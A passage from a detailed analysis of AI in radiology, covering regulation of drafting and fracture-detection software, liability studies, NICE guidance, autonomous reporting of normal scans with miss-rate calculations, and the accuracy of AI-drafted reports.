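- A system already on the market before August 2028 escapes the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

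The EU AI Act already requires companies and hospitals to take measures to support AI literacy among staff who use these systems, although the amended text doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of it. The Act also covers companies based outside the EU that sell there (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Until 2028, the Medical Device Regulation is the main law governing this software. It classifies diagnostic software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis is at least Class IIa, or Class IIb if an error could seriously worsen a patient's health. In both classes, an independent body must assess the product before it is sold. The certificate covers only the manufacturer's stated purpose. If that purpose is to prepare a draft for a radiologist, a hospital that gives the draft directly to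 emergency staff is using the product outside its certified purpose.

In the United Kingdom, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require a trained person to evaluate every X-ray and CT scan. The employer must authorise that person and ensure that the evaluation is recorded, but the regulations set no deadline for it. They also don't apply to MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation, so the case for a human reader of those scans has to rely on professional standards and device law.

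### Drafting products in December 2026

No company can yet sell software in the United States that drafts a report directly from the images. Palmer reported in June that the FDA had authorised none, and that radiology practices were using such tools in research approved by ethics boards. The FDA has since given a third drafting product its Breakthrough designation. The designation gives a company more frequent contact with the agency, flexible trial design where appropriate and priority review, but it doesn't permit sale. According to Harrison.ai, only 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation.

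The first designation for a drafting tool went to Cognita, whose parent company, Mosaic Clinical Technologies, belongs to the large practice Radiology Partners. The only product here that a company can sell for drafting is a2z-Drafter, which a2z Radiology AI (2026) has certified in Europe. The company's cleared products in the United States cover only triage.

| Product | Scans | Regulatory position |
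|---|---|---|
| Cognita CXR | Chest X-ray | FDA Breakthrough designation, March 2026; investigational |
| Aidoc First Read | Chest X-ray | FDA Breakthrough designation, June 2026, for four life-threatening findings; investigational |
| Harrison.ai's drafting software | Not specified in the announcement | FDA Breakthrough designation, November 2026; investigational |
| a2z-Drafter | CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis | Class IIb certificate in the EU; not FDA-cleared |

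All four companies say that a radiologist or other physician reviews the output, but review may be looser in research use. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut told Palmer that it planned to try First Read in emergency departments and intensive care units, and its chief clinical innovation officer spoke of giving the tool to clinicians who are comfortable looking at X-rays. In such a trial, the research protocol determines who may see a draft and when.

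Natoe AI (2026), a teleradiology firm in Florida, appears to contradict this picture. It advertises "FDA-cleared AI-generated structured pre-read drafts", which its radiologists review and sign before the ordering doctor receives anything. The announcement gives no device name or clearance number. Natoe AI had earlier described a service in which cleared models flag findings and its own platform then generates the draft. A company profile distinguishes even more clearly between the "FDA-approved" models that analyse images and the large language models that write the report.

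The clearance therefore seems to cover the detection software but not the drafting. If so, the FDA tested whether the detection model finds, say, a collapsed lung, but not whether the drafting model describes it correctly or adds a finding of its own. If the cleared models belong to the triage class, using their results to write findings would also go beyond what that class allows. A hospital buying the service should ask Natoe AI for the clearance number of every component and read the intended use of each.

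### How jurors judge a radiologist who used AI

If a signature makes one radiologist answerable for a report, that radiologist will want to know how a court would view a disagreement with the software. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) put this question to about 1,300 American adults in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer and whose patient was suing. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

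In the brain bleed case, 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used. When the AI had found the bleed and the radiologist had not, 73% did. When both had missed it, 50% did, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. The lung cancer case followed the same pattern. Participants were more lenient toward the radiologist if they learned how often the AI was wrong, so a radiologist's lawyer would want the software's error rates in evidence.

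These results give a radiologist a reason to leave an AI finding in the report even when she doubts it. Deleting the finding helps the patient if it is false, but if it is real, she could lose a lawsuit because she deleted it. Agreeing with a draft that says "no bleed" seems to give her little protection, so fear of a lawsuit gives her some reason to check the clean drafts too. The study covered only missed diagnoses. A radiologist who kept a false finding and sent a patient for a needless biopsy might also be sued, and jurors might judge that case differently.

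An older experiment found more protection in following AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice about treatment. Accepting advice to give standard care made the doctor look more reasonable, but rejecting advice to give unusual care offered no comparable protection. The doctor was choosing a treatment, for which there is a recognised standard, so the findings may not apply well to spotting a faint bleed.

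Both experiments asked people to judge short written cases on their own. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, many claims settle before trial, and in England judges, rather than juries, decide negligence cases. The findings are therefore better evidence of what radiologists might fear than of what they would have to pay in damages. But fear is enough to change how they edit AI drafts. The logs that let a hospital trace an error also preserve every AI finding that a radiologist deleted, and a patient's lawyer may be able to obtain those logs.

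### Blame without time to check

Critics of sign-off argue that it can protect the hospital and the software company better than the patient. If a radiologist with a long list approves a hundred fluent drafts and one contains an error, her name is on that report. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

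The objection is credible because companies promote AI drafting as a way to save time. In Harrison.ai's pilot study, showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49%. Some of that saving comes from less typing, which is harmless. But a radiologist who used to spend four minutes on a scan and now spends two may also be spending less time looking at the images, and the signature would not show this.

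The companies' accounts of the radiologist's job are hard to reconcile. a2z Radiology AI states that the physician independently reviews the complete study. Blankemeier told Palmer that the radiologist's work shifts from dictating to checking quality, editing and reviewing statements. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, said that a radiologist who doesn't trust the draft gets none of the benefit. Radiologists therefore have to trust the draft to get the savings, but be willing to doubt it to keep reports safe. A hospital gives them an impossible job if it sets their workload by the expected savings but holds them legally responsible for catching the draft's errors.

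Supporters can reply that blame should be shared more fairly while radiologists continue to review every report. The law already spreads the blame to some extent. NHS hospitals normally pay for the negligence of their employed staff, although a radiologist can still face her professional regulator. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. A patient harmed by a defective draft may then have a claim against the manufacturer as well as the hospital, but this would not give the radiologist more time.

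Someone would still be blamed for errors if hospitals released AI drafts unsigned. An emergency doctor who followed a wrong draft would have to explain why. That doctor usually has less training in reading images than a radiologist and has other patients waiting, and so may be less able to catch the error.

The objection is therefore mainly to the conditions under which radiologists sign. A hospital that relies on signatures should let radiologists discard the draft and report from scratch without counting this against their productivity. It should also base the length of their reading lists on how long the images take to examine. These measures would use up some of the time the software was meant to save, but a hospital unwilling to give up that time has a weak case for holding radiologists responsible for what they miss.

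## The case for showing AI findings to emergency clinicians at once

The nurse practitioner made the decision about the woman's wrist on Saturday evening with no radiologist to ask and without the AI's output, which was held until Tuesday. The main argument for showing AI findings immediately is that when the formal report arrives hours or days later, somebody with less training in reading X-rays has to act first, and a box around a faint crack is useful to that person only before the patient leaves.

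At many hospitals, other staff read images before a radiologist does. At Lillebaelt Hospital in Denmark, these first readers include junior doctors, medical students, trauma nurses and chiropractic staff (Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*). On evenings and weekends, one radiologist is available there, and only for findings that can't wait until the next day. A hospital in Milan has no radiologist at night (Albano, Vignati and colleagues, 2026, *Fracture Detection on Bone Radiographs*). Weekday nine-to-five reporting covers only 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

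During these hours, whether a clinician does better with the software than without it matters much more than whether the software is as good as a radiologist. In one study that NICE reviewed, emergency physicians using the BoneView software found 74% of fractures, up from 61% unaided. In another, sensitivity rose from 79% to 94% with the Rayvolve software. None of the key studies found a fall in specificity. The gain in practice is probably smaller, since none of the studies took place in UK urgent care.

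A false alarm is also usually easier to correct than a miss. A patient whose wrist is wrongly flagged as fractured may get a splint and an unnecessary clinic appointment. Experts told NICE that even a suspected hip fracture was highly unlikely to lead to needless surgery, because doctors would order a CT or MRI scan if they were unsure.

### What the clinician sees

At Lillebaelt, the clinician opens the X-ray in the PACS as usual and scrolls to the end to find a duplicate image with the software maker's name in the corner. A red box on the duplicate marks a suspected fracture. BoneView, which the Milan hospital uses, draws a solid box for a positive finding and a dotted box for a doubtful one. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) gives the cut-offs as scores of 90% and 50% respectively. An image with no box could therefore have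 scored 5% or 49%.

Staff need to know what the boxes mean before they start using them. In the English trial of RBfracture, which is also used at Lillebaelt, Novak and colleagues provide teaching sessions and written guidance on which patients and bones the software covers. They present it as an aid to the clinician's own judgement. If the software fails, staff continue without it.

Every X-ray still gets a formal report. In Milan a radiologist reads the night's X-rays the next morning. If the radiologist disagrees with the orthopaedic doctor, the two of them complete a discrepancy form, and the hospital can recall the patient. The AI box gives the first clinician some help without removing this later check.

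AI findings do not always reach clinicians at once. Jul and colleagues measured an average wait of 8 minutes for the AI result at Lillebaelt, with a range of 6 to 23. A clinician who already had the X-ray open had to close and reopen it to see the result. Of the 56 staff who answered a survey, 21 gave delay as a reason for not using the software.

### NICE's conditional approval

In January 2025, NICE accepted much of the argument for early display. Its *Recommendations* allow NHS urgent care services to use four fracture-detection products while the companies collect more evidence. They limit a fifth, qMSK, to research because NICE found no studies comparing staff with and without it.

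| Product | Ages | Bones covered | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | 2 and over | Limbs, ribs, middle and lower spine | Dislocation, fluid in a joint, bone lesions |
| RBfracture | 2 and over | Limbs, ribs | Fluid in the knee or elbow |
| Rayvolve | Any | Limbs, ribs | Dislocation, fluid in a joint, six chest conditions |
| TechCare Alert | Any | Limbs, ribs | Dislocation, fluid in the elbow, four chest conditions |
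| qMSK (research only) | Adults | Limbs, ribs | None listed |

The approval has conditions. Each product needs regulatory approval, including NHS England's check on digital products. The companies must confirm every year that the research is on course and submit the results after two years, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if they don't. Hospitals need a local protocol for cases where the clinician and the software disagree.

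NICE considers the clinical risk low because a clinician still makes the treatment decision and a radiologist or reporting radiographer still issues the definitive report. Its guidance therefore supports showing clinicians the boxes AI draws around suspected fractures before the formal report is ready, but not dropping that report. NICE didn't assess software that drafts whole reports.

NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) lists two essential evidence gaps: how accurate NHS urgent care staff are with the software, and how its use affects patients and services. The second includes how many people hospitals recall, how many go to a fracture clinic unnecessarily, and how many are harmed between the first decision and the formal report. NICE also wants researchers to record how the software performs alone, partly to detect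 automation bias. If staff using the software are no more accurate than the software alone, they may have stopped examining the images themselves.

The economic case is also unsettled. NICE's model assumed a price of £1 per scan, but experts put the set-up cost at £1,200 to £120,000 per centre. The model included pain as the only consequence of a missed fracture, which the committee thought understated the benefit of finding one. Even for the products that looked worthwhile, most estimates were too uncertain to rule out a net loss.

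Companies can make this evidence sound stronger than it is. On a page for buyers, AZmed says that 16 studies in NICE's review showed sensitivity rising from 86.5% to 95.5% with its product, Rayvolve. Only two of those studies included Rayvolve, and elsewhere on the page AZmed attributes those percentages to a single study.

NICE (2025) has since renumbered the guidance as HealthTech guidance 739 without changing the recommendations. It has also announced a programme to make selected technologies available across the whole NHS (*Faster, fairer access to HealthTech under new national programme*), but fracture software is not among the first topics. The two-year evidence period, counted from publication, ends in January 2027. Novak and colleagues designed their trial to fill some of the gaps, but had published only the protocol by August 2026. The Danish and Italian studies found no clear fall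 in changed treatment plans or recalls after the software was introduced.

### False reassurance and short lists

The most serious objection is that clinicians may be falsely reassured when the software misses a fracture. A radiologist who sees the fracture will usually trust her own reading, but a junior doctor who only half-suspects it may send the patient home because the software marked nothing. Albano and colleagues note that BoneView is weaker at detecting subtle fractures where the bone has not shifted, and some fractures typical of children. Tired clinicians are likely to miss the same fractures, so the software may offer the least help with the cases where they need it most.

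Staff seem partly aware of this, and sensibly trust a missing box less than a box. In the Lillebaelt survey, 54 of 56 said a box made them more confident that there was a fracture. A smaller majority, 32, said a missing box made them more confident in ruling one out, while 21 disagreed.

Supporters of early display can reply that the reader studies already include the fractures the software missed, and clinicians still found more fractures overall with its help. But those readers were not under the time pressure of a busy emergency department. NICE suggests that clinicians interpret the X-ray before they look at the AI result, which should help if they do it. A hospital could add a rule that a negative AI result never overrides the physical examination, so clinicians would splint a wrist if its tenderness suggested a fracture, even when the software marked none.

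Fast findings also need to be accurate. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes software that ran silently on 23,251 chest X-rays from an emergency department. Its median time was 10.6 seconds, compared with 3.3 hours for the radiologist's report. But it missed about a quarter of the rib fractures in those reports, and roughly three out of four X-rays it flagged had no rib fracture according to the radiologist. Some of those flags may have been right, since radiologists miss rib fractures too. Even so, a clinician who saw that many apparent false alarms would probably soon start ignoring the flags.

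Each product also covers only a short list of findings and body parts. BoneView can't analyse the neck, skull or face. NICE's list for RBfracture doesn't include bone lesions, so an X-ray showing a tumour in the upper arm but no fracture could come back without a box. A hurried doctor might read that result as "normal", even though the software had worked as intended. The list can also change between versions. The RBfracture version in the English trial covers the middle and lower spine, which NICE's list does not.

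### When a mark works as a report

Clinicians may also come to treat the AI's mark as the report. The workflow at Vestre Viken, a group of four hospitals in Norway, is designed to work this way. A radiographer takes the X-ray, and the AI tool BoneView returns a result in about a minute. If the result is negative, the patient goes home unless the emergency doctor asks for a consultation, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves clinical workflows in European hospital system*. Of 35,000 patients, radiographers discharged 8,500 directly, which saved a combined 250 days of waiting.

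Going home sooner benefits people who would otherwise wait for hours with a sprain. But the software's negative result now sends those patients home by default, rather than advising a clinician who has already examined the X-ray and reached a view. AuntMinnie's account gives no number for fractures missed among the 8,500 patients. If 1% had a missed fracture, that would be 85 people.

A hospital that starts by treating the AI's boxes as advice could end up with the same arrangement without deciding to, especially on a crowded night. A full AI draft would make this easier because it already reads like a report.

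### Reordering the queue instead

Supporters of holding AI findings until a radiologist signs off prefer to use triage software to speed up the formal report. Clinicians then get an earlier answer without having to judge an unsigned finding.

The largest study of this approach comes from SimonMed, an American chain of outpatient imaging centres. SimonMed (2026) analysed more than 510,000 bone and joint X-rays from over 200 centres. The data run from before the company introduced the software in 2022 to its full use in 2025. For X-rays showing a fracture, the mean time to a report fell by 83.8%, from about two days to under eight hours. Reports on X-rays without fractures also became faster.

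That last result shows that reordering can't be the whole explanation. If the same radiologists read the same number of scans at the same speed, moving some forward pushes the others back. Suppose 11% of the X-rays show a fracture and each of those is read 40 hours sooner. The rest would then wait about five hours longer on average. Instead, they waited less, so SimonMed must have gained reading capacity or changed its workflow in some other way.

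The study compared the period before the software with the period after it and had no control group, so it can't separate these causes. Several things changed or may have changed:

- **Reading speed.** In SimonMed's 2023 pilot, radiologists saw the AI's boxes beside the original X-rays, according to AuntMinnie's *AI cuts time for radiologists reporting fractures on x-rays*. The boxes may have made reading itself quicker.
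- **Alerts.** The pilot also sent email notifications three times a day. Emails based on something simpler than AI, such as the referrer's level of suspicion, might have produced part of the gain.
- **The patients.** The share of X-rays with a detected fracture rose from 10.6% to 14.7% in figures from SimonMed (2024). The "fracture" groups before and after may therefore contain different kinds of injury.
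- **Staff and sites.** SimonMed could have hired radiologists, shared work between centres differently or closed slow sites during those three years.

Still, the software probably explains some of the improvement. In the pilot, the mean fell from 47.5 hours in a month without it to 8.5 hours in a month with it, and gradual hiring is unlikely to explain such a quick drop. AZmed also reports that SimonMed's trauma X-rays increased by 20% in 2023, which should have made reports slower. The 2026 result therefore mainly suggests that an early gain lasted. Independent researchers would need to confirm it, because SimonMed has been AZmed's partner since 2023 and SimonMed's chief medical officer presented the findings.

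British evidence for faster reading is weaker. The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* credits chest X-ray software with helping radiologists analyse scans in an average of four days. It compares this with a previous eight days for "the most complex cases", so the two figures may not describe similar scans.

Even if reordering caused SimonMed's entire improvement, it would not have helped the nurse practitioner on Saturday evening. An eight-hour wait is fine for an outpatient whose doctor is expecting a letter, but most people with a sore wrist have left the emergency department by then. The pilot's alerts went out at 8 a.m., noon and 3 p.m., so an alert for an X-ray taken at 8 p.m. would not have gone out until morning. A faster report on Sunday would still have helped, because the hospital could have recalled the patient two days sooner.

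A hospital worried about false reassurance could show AI findings to emergency clinicians only when no reader is on duty, and use the software to reorder the queue the rest of the time. NICE expects less benefit from showing the findings where a formal report arrives before the patient leaves. Lillebaelt ran its software only at night and on weekends for the first year, then made it available around the clock.

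## The case for letting AI report some normal scans alone

Autonomous reporting gives radiologists fewer scans to read, unlike triage software, which changes only the reading order. No human reads the scans that AI classes as clearly normal.

Many of the scans radiologists read are normal. Oxipit, which sells autonomous reporting software, says about half of the chest X-rays at Leiden University Medical Centre are normal. Vara, a Berlin company, puts the share in breast screening at around 97%, and European programmes read every mammogram twice.

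Radiologists are also scarce. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026) cites research finding that the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, while recruitment into the specialty lagged behind. The 76-year-old woman whose report of a possible lung cancer took 12 days was presumably in a queue with many people whose lungs were fine. Supporters of autonomous reporting find it hard to justify having radiologists read those people's scans while patients like her wait.

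Patients with normal scans could also benefit, because they might get a final report within minutes. But Oxipit's software reads chest X-rays and Vara's reads mammograms, so the woman with the wrist fracture would benefit only if her hospital used the radiologist time saved to read bone X-rays on weekends.

### How software clears a scan

The software first gives each scan a score for how likely it is to be abnormal. In a Danish study described in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, the AI made 85 predictions about each X-ray and the highest became the score for the whole image, so one suspicious finding was enough to mark the X-ray as possibly abnormal.

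The hospital or the manufacturer then sets a threshold. The software automatically reports any scan that scores below it as normal, and every other scan goes to a radiologist. To choose the threshold, a team runs the software on old scans with known findings and looks for a score that almost no abnormal scan falls below. With a lower threshold, the software misses fewer abnormal scans but also reports fewer scans on its own.

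The Danish researchers tried three thresholds on X-rays from 1,961 hospital patients. Two chest radiologists had classed 1,231 of the X-rays as abnormal and 730 as normal. The counts here follow from percentages in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*

| Sensitivity of the AI | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | About 1 |
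| 99.0% | 344 | About 12 |
| 98.0% | 385 | About 25 |

Going from 99.0% to 98.0% clears only 41 more normal X-rays and about 12 more abnormal ones, so nearly a quarter of the extra scans cleared are mistakes. One of these mistakes was the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. Her radiologist had reported it and sent her for a CT scan. The AI missed it only at the loosest of the three thresholds.

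Exclusion rules keep some patients out of the automatic route whatever their score. Oxipit's product, ChestLink, is only for adults, and Vara's autonomous mode is for organised screening, so it does not cover a woman who has found a lump. A hospital could add its own exclusions, such as blurred images or patients already being treated for cancer.

Hospitals can introduce autonomous reporting in stages. Oxipit begins by running ChestLink on a site's past X-rays and reports. Sectra's online marketplace listing for the product, *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI*, recommends full autonomy for departments that already run a semi-autonomous version and are ready to take normal scans off the radiologists' list.

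Once the software reports alone, the hospital has to watch for changes in its performance. Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks new mammography equipment, the number of cancers found and the share of women called back for more tests. If these figures move outside set limits, the site returns to full human reading.

This kind of monitoring can reveal that something has changed, but it doesn't identify the patients whose scans the software wrongly cleared. To find them, radiologists have to reread a large random sample of cleared scans. If 0.2% of cleared scans are misses, a sample of 500 will contain one on average. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.2%, radiologists would have to reread about 1,500 cleared scans and find no misses.

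These audits matter more for autonomous reports than for AI boxes in an emergency department, because no radiologist is due to read the scan afterwards.

### What hospitals can buy, and what they use

In September 2026, Vara obtained the first European certificate for AI that reports screening mammograms as normal with no radiologist involved. According to Vara's press release, the device is in Class IIb, and at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram that the software doesn't clear. The company does not expect screening programmes to adopt it immediately, and national guidelines may not allow them to.

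Vara cites a large German study, PRAIM, as important evidence for the certificate. The study, published by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, compared double reading by radiologists with and without AI support. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. But The Next Web notes in *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that PRAIM did not test autonomous reporting, and that radiologists chose when to use the software. The study is good evidence that Vara's AI helps radiologists, but much weaker evidence about what happens when no radiologist reads the scan.

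ChestLink, certified in Europe some years earlier, reports and signs off normal chest X-rays. It sends the rest to radiologists with any of 75 possible findings marked. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found no large studies of how national health systems might pay for such products or fit them into their services.

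Some deployments sound more autonomous than they are. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) describes software that two English trusts used as decision support on X-rays ordered by family doctors. In Birmingham, researchers compared ChestLink with 82,761 old chest X-ray reports, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. Aditya Kale, who worked on that research, told Oxipit that going straight to full deployment "might be a step too far at this point".

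The largest trial under working conditions took place in Moscow. Vasilev, who also led that study, reports that software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 preventive chest X-rays and that costs fell by 43.7% over five months. The review uses radiologists' reports as its reference standard, so radiologists presumably read these X-rays too.

### How often a cleared scan is abnormal

Results are very different for hospital patients and healthy people having a routine check. This table combines chest X-ray studies from Vasilev and colleagues' review with a trial at five NHS sites, reported in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026). The studies used different products and thresholds, and several of the percentages are calculated from counts in the two papers.

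| Who had the X-rays | X-rays | Share abnormal | Share cleared by AI | Abnormal share of those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospital patients | 1,529 | 72% | 8.5% | 7.7% |
| Singapore hospital patients | 20,944 | 61% | 28.6% | 5.0% |
| Patients at five NHS sites | 63,083 | About 47% | 20% | About 6% |
| Koreans at health checks | 5,887 | 11% | 42.9% | 0.7% |
| Visa applicants in the Emirates | 1,309,443 | 1.5% | 71.5% | 0.08% |

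The Danish row comes from *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, an early independent test of ChestLink by Plesner, Müller and colleagues. AuntMinnie reported that the software cleared 120 of 429 normal X-rays, or 28%. Vasilev and colleagues enter that 28% as the share of all X-rays cleared, which is more than three times the actual share. Their average of 42.3% cleared also gives a study of 810 X-rays the same weight as one of a million, so a hospital can learn little from it about what to expect.

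A cleared scan labelled "abnormal" may show nothing clinically significant. At the NHS sites, the AI ran for a year without affecting anyone's care and cleared 12,422 X-rays. The researchers' text-sorting software labelled the reports for about 750 of them abnormal. The software was wrong about 412 of those reports, and expert reviewers judged only 31 of the remaining misses clinically significant. Storey and colleagues put the miss rate at 0.05%, dividing those 31 by all 63,083 X-rays. The rate is 0.25%, or one in 400, among the cleared X-rays, which are the ones that would have gone without a human reading.

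The Moscow figures need similar care. The software missed 290 abnormal X-rays, about 9 for every 10,000 it cleared, which is a low rate. Vasilev and colleagues also list a sensitivity of 99.9% and no false alarms among more than half a million X-rays. They list 45% of a general population as abnormal, though the review gives the usual range as 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted every X-ray the software didn't clear as abnormal, which would make the sensitivity look far better than it was. The review describes the technology as ready for clinical practice but rates the certainty of its own evidence as low.

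The best test of an autonomous strategy for mammograms comes from Córdoba, Spain. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a prospective study of 31,301 women whose scans went through two strategies. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, the software Transpara cleared the low-risk scans and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The second strategy cut the radiologists' reading by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also raised the share of women called back for tests from 4.8% to 5.5%, about 220 more women.

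ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, says the AI strategy missed 11 cancers and standard reading missed 54 (*New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026)). For 10 of those 11, only one of the two radiologists had spotted the cancer, so they were probably hard to see. Even if all 11 were on scans the AI cleared, that is about one missed cancer per 1,800 cleared scans. The difference of 43 cancers is larger than the roughly 31 implied by the detection rates, so the two counts may use different definitions of a miss.

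Radiologists found the extra cancers on the scans they still read, where they had AI support, so those cancers aren't evidence that letting AI clear scans alone helps. With AI support on every scan, radiologists might have found just as many, plus some of the 11. A Swedish randomised trial of AI-supported screening kept at least one radiologist on every scan, and its first author, Jessie Gommers, told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing staff.

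### Working out the misses

A hospital can estimate how many abnormal scans would go out with a normal report:

missed cases = scans × share cleared × (1 − negative predictive value)

If an AI cleared 30% of 10,000 scans with a negative predictive value of 99.8%, it would miss six cases among the 3,000 scans it cleared (3,000 × 0.002).

The hospital can't assume that another site's negative predictive value of 99.8% will hold for its own scans, because this value falls as the share of abnormal scans rises. Suppose the six misses occurred among 10,000 scans, 5% of them abnormal. The software would have missed 6 of 500 abnormal scans, a sensitivity of 98.8%, and cleared 2,994 of 9,500 normal ones.

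At a hospital where half the scans are abnormal, the same software at the same threshold would miss 1.2% of 5,000 abnormal scans, or 60. It would clear only about 1,640 scans in total, because fewer are normal. The negative predictive value would drop to 96.3%, and the hospital would get ten times as many misses and about half the saving. In practice the sensitivity would change too, since hospital patients have different diseases from people at a routine check.

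Where disease is rare, even poor software can have a high negative predictive value. The review includes an Indian study of about a million X-rays in which the software had a negative predictive value of 99.9% but missed a third of the abnormal X-rays.

### What a radiologist would have missed

Radiologists also miss abnormalities, so six misses may or may not be worse than current practice. Plesner and colleagues found that ChestLink identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while the original hospital reports identified 72.3%. This comparison is unfair to radiologists because ChestLink also did not clear 309 of the 429 normal X-rays (72%), and a radiologist who called that many normal X-rays abnormal would rarely miss an abnormality either.

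When researchers in the later Danish study set the AI to about the same sensitivity as the hospital reports (87.2%), it made critical misses in 2.2% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, according to HCPLive. Louis Plesner, who led the study, thinks the radiologists did better because they take the patient's condition into account. He concludes that AI must be more sensitive than a radiologist to report alone without lowering the standard of care.

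Judging autonomous reporting requires knowing how many of the six missed cases a radiologist would have caught when reading the same 3,000 scans. Overall miss rates are not enough, because the scans that software clears are not a typical mix. If a radiologist would have caught four of the six, autonomous reporting adds four misses, because the other two patients would have received a normal report anyway.

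This is difficult to measure. *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* used AI to search 25,104 X-rays that radiologists had already reported, and hospital radiologists confirmed clinically relevant misses in 35 of them, or 0.14%. That is a minimum, because the search could find only what the AI detected. The rate also covers all X-rays, so it isn't comparable with the one in 400 from the NHS trial. In a fair test, radiologists would read the cleared scans without knowing the AI's result, and a separate panel would decide which was right, ideally using later scans.

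On the cleared scans, autonomous reporting can't find anything that a radiologist would have missed, because the software has called all of them normal, but it can spare healthy patients a radiologist's false alarms. Any gain in detection has to come from the scans that radiologists still read. In the example with 5% abnormal, those include 494 abnormal scans, and radiologists would miss about 63 of them at the 12.8% miss rate found in the Danish reports. If the freed time helped them find four of those 63, the hospital would miss no more abnormal scans in total than if radiologists read every scan.

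That seems achievable. Vasilev and colleagues suggest that long runs of normal X-rays may make radiologists more likely to overlook something. But the chest X-ray studies described here mostly measured what software would have cleared, not whether radiologists did better afterwards. The gain also depends on the hospital letting radiologists keep the time they save.

### The dispute over New York's public hospitals

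Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, wants to use at least some of that time to save money. "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment," he told a panel on 25 March 2026, if hospitals were ready to take on the regulations. His proposal, reported in Radiology Business' *CEO of America’s largest public hospital system says he’s ready to replace*, was narrower. AI would read images first and radiologists would check those it flagged as abnormal, with breast screening as a main example.

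David Lubarsky, who runs another New York hospital network, said on the same panel that a negative AI result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 for women not at high risk. For comparison, calling every mammogram normal would be wrong only about 63 times in 10,000, based on Córdoba's standard detection rate.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that any attempt at AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients, and that only someone with no understanding of radiology would suggest it. Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, responded more mildly. It supports technology that strengthens doctors' judgement and said it would ask Katz to clarify his remarks.

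Suhail's warning fits software that reads every scan alone much better than it fits a strict threshold on screening mammograms, where the Córdoba results are encouraging. Katz's "great deal of radiologists" is also hard to defend, because the AI in the NHS trial cleared a fifth of chest X-rays, and those were probably among the quickest to read. The American College of Radiology and the RSNA also objected in their 2020 letter to the FDA that algorithms often perform poorly when they move between patient populations, according to AuntMinnie's *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*.

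Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's public health system, questioned the savings. He said in a talk reported in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* that radiologists' pay is under 1% of the system's $9.2 billion budget. Replacing every radiologist would save less than $92 million a year, before paying for the software, and the system expects an annual deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

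## How accurate AI drafts are before and after radiologists edit them

Unlike software that only decides whether a scan is normal, drafting software describes every scan it receives, including abnormal ones. A radiologist then edits and signs the draft. The difference between the error rates before and after editing is how much sign-off improves accuracy, but none of the main studies has counted errors in the same reports at both points.

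AI drafts don't have to be perfect to match current practice. *RADAR* (2026), which presents a set of test cases for software that checks reports, states that about 3–5% of routine readings contain a discrepancy, with a higher share in emergency imaging. In large retrospective studies, about 2.6% of emergency readings had a discrepancy serious enough to require notifying a physician directly.

### Drafts that nobody has edited

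Mosaic Clinical Technologies, the parent company of Cognita, announced by far the largest of these studies in November 2026. Its researchers ran Cognita's drafting models on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already reported without AI: 100,000 chest X-rays, 66,198 X-rays of bones and abdomens, and 71,707 CT scans. They compared each draft with the original report for a list of 50 significant conditions. Panels of American radiologists then reviewed a random subset of the scans on which the draft, the report or both mentioned a finding, without knowing where each finding came from.

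Reviewers rated 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. For bones and abdomens, 3.7% of drafts contained a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of reports. The chest figures count errors of any severity, so they can't be compared with the bone and abdomen figures. Mosaic published no percentages for CT in its announcement, and said only that the drafts' rate of significant errors was "comparable to or lower than" that of the reports.

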